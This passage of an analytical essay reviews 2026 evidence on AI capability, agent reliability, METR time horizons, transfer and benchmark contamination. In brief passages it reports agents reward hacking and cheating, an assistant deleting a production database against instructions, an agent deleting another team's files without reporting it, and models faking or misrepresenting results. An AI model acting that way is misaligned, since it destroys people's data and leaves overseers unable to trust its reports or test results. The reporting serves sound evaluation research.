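By this estimate, the offline entry used about 30 times as much energy as a brain. The estimate excludes the energy used to train the model and run the rest of the computer, and to raise and educate the person. People still have a clear energy advantage, as in Cannell's comparison of brains and chips. But the best offline score rose sixtyfold in about four months on the same hardware, so better models and software can narrow the gap without more power. The offline entry may even have outscored a typical individual, because the ten people who played each of those five easier public games averaged at most 67%.

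### Closed games and open-ended tasks

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is one. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing moves while the player thinks. A wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves, and the player can often see the mistake in the next picture. A person in a new job may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, and the goal may change in the meantime.

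The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, considers Astra impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbolic models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The 55 hidden games test whether a model can adapt to new rules, which is a broader test than Go or driving, but not whether it can do so when the rules are partly random, other people are involved, or nobody can say exactly what counts as success. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

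## Whether AI agents become reliable as they become capable

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn an unfamiliar task quickly. People who give work to an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database, also need it to do the same task correctly every time. If agents' average scores kept rising but their reliability stopped improving, that would support the plateau version of the claim.

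Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They work at Princeton University, and two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

### Five runs of every task

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

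Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, but small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change an answer. They then repeated the tasks with three kinds of change:

- *Reworded instructions.* GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One example asks for the "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
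- *Faults.* Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of running into a simulated failure, such as a timeout.
- *A changed environment.* Dates, field names and the layout of data took a new form with the same meaning.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.

### How the scores work

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then:

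outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent solves in four out of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task it solves in three runs scores 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs, not success. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on ten tasks. One always solves the same six tasks and scores 1, so its owner can give the other four to a person. The other solves every task in three out of five runs and scores 0.04, so its owner can't tell which runs to trust.

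An earlier version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. Readers noticed the mistake, and the formula was corrected. The new formula measures only the runs that took place, so with just five runs, it scores agents slightly too high. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would score 0.49 on average, because it would sometimes succeed all five times by luck.

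*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when a user rewords the tasks scores 0.85.

*Predictability* depends on the agent's confidence, c, and on the outcome, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Two other scores show where these losses come from. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

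The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency here also includes whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources on each run. Rule violations are reported separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

### Evidence for and against a plateau

The tracker gives each agent's scores, averaged over both benchmarks. The table compares three of the 15.

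| Measure | Least accurate agent | GPT-5.5 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Similar types of action on each run | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
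| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.69** | **0.84** | **0.85** |

The best evidence that reliability plateaus as agents become more capable comes from the GAIA benchmark. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.82, and one with 79.2% accuracy has 0.84. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of the questions right but scored only 0.79 for reliability, mainly because its outcome consistency was 0.60. Its reliability score on τ-bench was higher, at 0.89 (Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a structured task, such as changing a booking, leaves fewer ways to go wrong than an open-ended web search.

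Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents also succeeded less often when users reworded a request. Their scores for robustness to rewording, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the lowest-scoring agent lost about a quarter of its successes.

Other measures, including calibration, improved a great deal. One agent scored 0.36 on calibration, meaning its confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average, while the best agent was off by 7. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount.

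Under injected faults, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face a lasting failure on only about 2% of calls.

The tracker's figures also show less of a plateau than the paper's summary describes. The six most accurate agents are the six most reliable overall, and the four most accurate have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The accuracy and reliability scales are also hard to compare, because even the worst agent scores 0.69 for reliability. The most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, which is 58% less than the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. Its share of failed tasks is 70% lower. Reliability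 therefore lags behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models of autumn 2026.

### The missing human scores

Rabanser and colleagues didn't test people on these measures. The only human result they give is that people typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right, a higher share than any of the 15 agents got.

That figure does not determine how consistent people are. If people had the same 90% chance on every question, their outcome consistency would be 0.64. If they always failed the same tenth of the questions, it would be 1. The most accurate agent's outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84, lies between the two. It is also unknown how much accuracy people would lose on hastily typed questions, or how well their confidence would match their results. The study therefore shows that agents are unreliable, but not that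 they are less consistent, robust or predictable than people.

Measuring people would take some ingenuity, because a person remembers the first attempt. Researchers could use sets of closely similar tasks instead.

### Would enough capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention even as models become more capable. They accept that a model that never fails would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer, but they call this point "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two imperfect agents can have the same accuracy but very different weaknesses. On GAIA, for example, one agent with an accuracy of 33.2% scored 0.62 under faults, while another with 34.4% scored 1.00.

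This is a good reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability will plateau permanently. An agent with an average accuracy of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so consistency can stay low only while accuracy does. Harder benchmarks don't support a lasting plateau either, because the claim is about the tasks people face, and new benchmarks don't make those tasks harder.

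### Compounding errors

A common argument predicts that agents will remain unreliable on long tasks because small errors add up. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single error ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent, then:

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
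| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is more likely to fail than succeed at a task of 69 or more steps.

The same formula applies to people. A typist who hits a wrong key once in 100 strokes has about a two-in-a-billion chance of typing 2,000 characters without a mistake. Typists still produce clean pages because they notice their mistakes and correct them. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step noticed and repaired nine errors in ten, its effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%.

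Some evidence suggests that checking helps agents. Kirgis (2025), in *HAL lightning talk*, reports that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. Part of that difference may arise because easier tasks are also easier to check. Checking afterward also cannot undo an irreversible mistake, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

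Errors don't have to be independent, either. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per step is still 1%, yet it succeeds at 99% of tasks, however long they are. The formula therefore can't predict how agents will do on long tasks without measurements of how their errors cluster and how many of those errors the agents repair.

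### Time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures success on long tasks directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a stated probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually works several times faster. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

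METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In one way of writing it, the chance of success on a task of d minutes is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₂ d))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, α reflects success on one-minute tasks, and β is the change each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is 2^(−α/β) minutes. For GPT-5, α was 4.1 and β was −0.58, which gives a horizon of a little over two hours.

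| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The figures for GPT-5 come from an older set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* later raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours after the correction.

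The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to anyone who relies on an agent. Opus 4.6 could do half of the tasks that take an expert a long working day, but a user who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time had to keep to tasks of about an hour. When GPT-5 came out, the forum user tdko argued in *tdko's shortform* that its 80% horizon was strong evidence against the forecast *AI 2027*, which implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. Two months after that date, Opus 4.6 was still far short of four hours.

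Even so, the 80% horizon grew about a hundredfold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. This growth is consistent with the Princeton results, because those scores are designed to separate reliability from accuracy, while a time horizon grows whenever a model solves more tasks. As models improve, they can dependably do longer tasks, but they still complete slightly longer ones only some of the time.

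These results don't fit the compounding-error formula. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The actual ratios are larger, so success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts from shorter ones. Success rates also vary too much among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

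### Limits of the measurements

An 80% success rate is still far from reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is a conjecture.

METR has warned since May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated how long the rest take. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that such intervals overlap even for models with obviously different abilities, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

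In METR's analysis, the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 89 days from 2024 on. It shows no sign of levelling off, although a plateau at several days would be hard to detect because the test has so few long tasks.

### People also fail at long tasks

METR's human testers, like AI models, succeeded less often on longer tasks. Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares these experts' curve with those of AI models. The experts' α was 2.55 and their β −0.39, which gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. The table shows approximate success rates from the two curves.

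| Length of task | Human experts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 35% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 was more likely than the experts to succeed at tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, and less likely at longer ones. The post proposes this crossing point as a better measure of progress toward the human level than a fixed success rate, which people don't maintain on long tasks either. The chances of success for Claude Opus 4.5 and the experts fall at almost the same rate as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally. The late crossing means that Opus 4.5 did better than the experts, on average, at every length METR tested.

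This result depends heavily on how well the human testers did. If people had succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes. There are good reasons to think the testers could have done better. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, some people gave up, some handed in a wrong answer, and others hit an eight-hour limit that didn't apply to the models. METR considers the testers' incentives too weak for a firm comparison. The testers also lacked the background knowledge that employees have of their own projects.

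The curves are even less informative about high reliability. Extended to a 99% success rate, they would give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute and the experts one of under two seconds, which is implausibly short for skilled programmers. A fair comparison would need well-motivated people, tasks with few flaws, and enough attempts by both people and AI to count rare failures.

### How often do agents cheat?

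Some agents only appear to succeed, through *reward hacking*, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Kirgis describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while working on a benchmark question, came across the benchmark's own page in a web search and took the answer from it. The Princeton team had to close three such routes to GAIA's answers, and METR checks its runs for cheating before it publishes a result. Such failures are especially harmful to reliability because users may not notice them.

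In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

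| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a headline that presents such cheating as a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but it is less safe to infer from a low rate that a model will behave well at work, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it.

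Gray Swan compares the models only with one another, so its figures can't show whether people would cheat less. But a high cheating rate probably isn't inevitable for language models or for systems with limited resources. All five models have limited resources, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. Even among Google's three models, the highest rate is almost eight times the lowest.

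## Whether gains on one kind of task carry over to others

A developer with a limited budget could cover far more of the tasks people face if training a model on one task also improved its performance on others. Researchers call this effect *transfer*. With little transfer, the developer has to pay for each ability separately, so the budget limits how wide a range of tasks the system can handle. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, but this can happen without transfer.

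### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one figure per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The approach, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

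C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A statistical program estimates all three from the scores alone. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score, 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

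The table shows expected scores on two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last row applies the formula to the October leaders.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |

A single number predicts the benchmark scores well, which it would not do if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

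Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captures about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. Most of the remaining variation looks like noise.

Other data sets give similar results. *Messier* (2026) used records of AI agents' attempts at tasks to give each model a single score. The resulting ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), scores fitted with a single factor had a median correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Across 39 models and 14 benchmarks, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a strong "positive manifold", the psychologists' term for test scores that all tend to rise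 together.

However, researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found a single general factor with another from the same year that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The result depends on which tests are analysed, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

People's scores on a wide range of cognitive tests are also correlated, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The way researchers collect AI models' scores inflates the correlation between them, so the higher figure for AI doesn't by itself show that models have more general ability than people do.

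### Why correlation doesn't prove transfer

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. Likewise, Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A fairer comparison with people would use models released within a few months of one another.

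The choice of models also matters, because the index mostly covers models whose developers wanted them to be good at everything. Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions that highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Many specialized models never get one, because a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, and a protein-folding program, for example, can't take most of the tests.

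Those developers train on many subjects at once. Suppose a company has a mathematics team and a law team, and neither team's training data affects the other's scores. If each team adds ten points to its own score with every release, the two scores will be perfectly correlated without any transfer. Epoch AI calls a world like this "contingent". Benchmark scores look much the same in the opposite, "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance everywhere and raising it improves the model at everything.

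The second component in Epoch AI's analysis separates models that are good at working with software tools from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized the first group as Anthropic's Claude models, so the component was named "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component is only borderline significant.

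People with large vocabularies also tend to be better at imagining how a shape looks when it turns, but memorizing a dictionary wouldn't improve anyone's spatial skills. Because two skills can be correlated without training in one improving the other, researchers who want to measure transfer have to train a system on one subject and test it on others.

### Training a model only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that can continue a text but that its developer hasn't yet turned into an assistant. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways:

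- *Imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept those with the right final answer, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them word by word.
- *Reinforcement learning*. The model wrote its own solutions, and training made it more likely to write the kind that reached the right answer.

They then tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (science, coding, planning and medicine), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following formatting instructions. The table gives average scores out of 100. The imitation scores are for the version in which the teacher wrote out its full reasoning.

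| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. But imitation more than halved the model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning, a clear case of negative transfer. The score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after imitation, but was 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. In most of them, the gains hadn't carried over to other subjects, and the training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

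A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already write, while imitation pulls the model towards another model's way of writing. The reinforcement-learning models' word probabilities did stay closer to the original model's. The evidence from the models' internal activity is mixed. On mathematics, this activity shifted by 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although the scores differed by 32 points.

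The amount of positive transfer is less certain than the damage from imitation. On the planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with imitation. Excluding that test, the average score for other reasoning rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with imitation. A model that only continues texts may also be more capable than its scores suggest, because it often doesn't answer in the required form. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from learning to answer questions at all.

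Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, this ratio is 29.3% for tasks that need little reasoning. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from one test of answering questions about a conversation, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2.

The experiment shows that two systems of the same design and size, trained on the same problems, can differ greatly in how far their gains carry over, so limited resources alone don't make transfer poor. But the experiment covered only one fairly small model, and the largest developers don't seem to rely on transfer. Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in specialized training environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to if training in mathematics and coding improved everything else, though they might want the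 extra data even if transfer were strong.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether high benchmark scores carry over to ordinary office work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the organization's standard for its own employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

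In an October round of the test, for example, six slightly older models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no help.

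Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the paper cautions that this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

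The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up an unwritten pattern or use judgement. In a trial experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's style before designing a graphic, but it still crammed in too much information. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

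A low score understates how serious Astra's mistake is, because a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion about other models, and the output contained no sign of the error. Catching such a mistake requires noticing that an odd result might be one's own fault, which good researchers do in any field.

However, the human baseline in this test is demanding, because Epoch AI's staff are specialists who know the house style and can ask colleagues questions. Most people would also fall short if they had to design an experiment, build a data tool and produce a publishable graphic in one attempt each. The test therefore shows that the models can't replace this team, but not that they are less capable than a typical person across these tasks.

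The choice of tasks also affects how much progress AI appears to make. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, future rounds will continue to show failures even as AI takes over more of the work.

Results from groups other than Epoch AI also suggest that AI has difficulty with open-ended work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Using an AI as the grader doesn't solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example in which GPT-5.5 faked an image of a 3D design. To notice the fake, a grader has to open the design file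 and inspect its geometry, which an AI that struggles with the software won't do. Benchmarks with automatic grading may therefore miss some weaknesses that an employer would notice.

### Record results and ordinary failures

In the same autumn, AI produced some of the best work ever done in theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

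Performance on other tasks is much less impressive. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It is a sign of breadth that a general-purpose language model can control a body at all, but a healthy person's movements fail far less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

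Long games show a similar gap. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their attempts at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The original game might be in the models' training data, so Epoch AI's researchers also tested the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its attempts at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Some of the models' skill evidently carried over to the newer game.

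Even fields that seem closely related don't always advance together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the ECI for mathematics, but 164 on the version for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. That three-point gap is modest. On the general ECI scale, it would raise an expected score from 50% to 56% on WeirdML and to 65% on ARC-AGI. But the pattern seems to have continued in the next version. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering.

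METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Time horizons have also grown exponentially outside software, but their levels differ between fields. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. With a hundredfold difference, a model with a ten-hour horizon in one field would have a six-minute horizon in another.

Even with such a gap, if horizons in both fields grew at the same rate, the weaker field would reach the same levels as the stronger one, but later. Suppose both double every 89 days, the rate METR has measured on its main set of tasks since 2024. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so the weaker field would be about 19 months behind. The gap would remain, but both fields would eventually pass any fixed human level. Whether fields such as managing people or caring for patients follow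 the same trend is unknown, because tests with automatic grading rarely cover them.

### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

High scores can also come from flaws in the tests. A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution from that data instead of working it out. Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks largely because of contamination and faulty questions.

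Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that many developers had used to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected solutions that worked. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

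The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the rest may contain others. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse, whereas contamination makes it look better by letting it reuse remembered solutions. A model that could solve none of the 82 faulty problems honestly could score at most about 84%. The best systems were already scoring near 80%, so further gains would have revealed little about their programming skill.

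Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test is also harder. Scores have since risen a great deal, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Part of that rise could come from new contamination, but the original 23% is no longer evidence that models fail when they haven't memorized the answers.

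Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, is generally hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which some commercial models guessed the wording of wrong answers that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is difficult to explain unless the models had been trained on those questions. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

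These flaws probably explain part of the gap between benchmark scores and office work. They can't explain the greatest successes, since a model couldn't have seen a leaked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when no proof existed. They also don't explain why Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because designers often build benchmarks to compare AI with earlier AI, not with people, and because they choose tasks that are easy to grade.

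### Human level or narrow gains?

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI is already at the human level. The range of subjects in which current models do well supports this, at least if the baseline is one ordinary person, since hardly anyone can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and also solve hard mathematical problems. Being weak at one task, as a great mathematician might be at making clear charts, doesn't rule out general intelligence.

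Landgrebe and Smith attribute the same scores to training data that overlap with the tests. The contingent world is a more moderate version of this view, in which the gains are real but each comes from separate effort. The results from mathematics and unfamiliar games are strong evidence that models do more than repeat what they have seen. The claim that they lack a single ability that improves everything at once has better support, but the evidence is still incomplete.

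Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes a position between the two. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist mainly of simple errors or invented facts.

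An uneven system can have a higher average score than people but a lower worst score, like the AI in the invented comparison with an accountant. This unevenness is an obstacle to general robustness, because a job usually needs several abilities and one weak ability can spoil the result. But it isn't a reason to expect improvement to stop at the human level. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training on every kind of task. In a contingent world, developers would have to pay for each improvement, and the range of tasks AI does well would grow only while their money and computing power lasted.

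If AI could design the training for each new subject by itself, broad ability might take far fewer resources to build, even if gains in one subject didn't carry over to others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence that AI can't yet do this.

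## Forecasting world events as a test of a near-human ceiling

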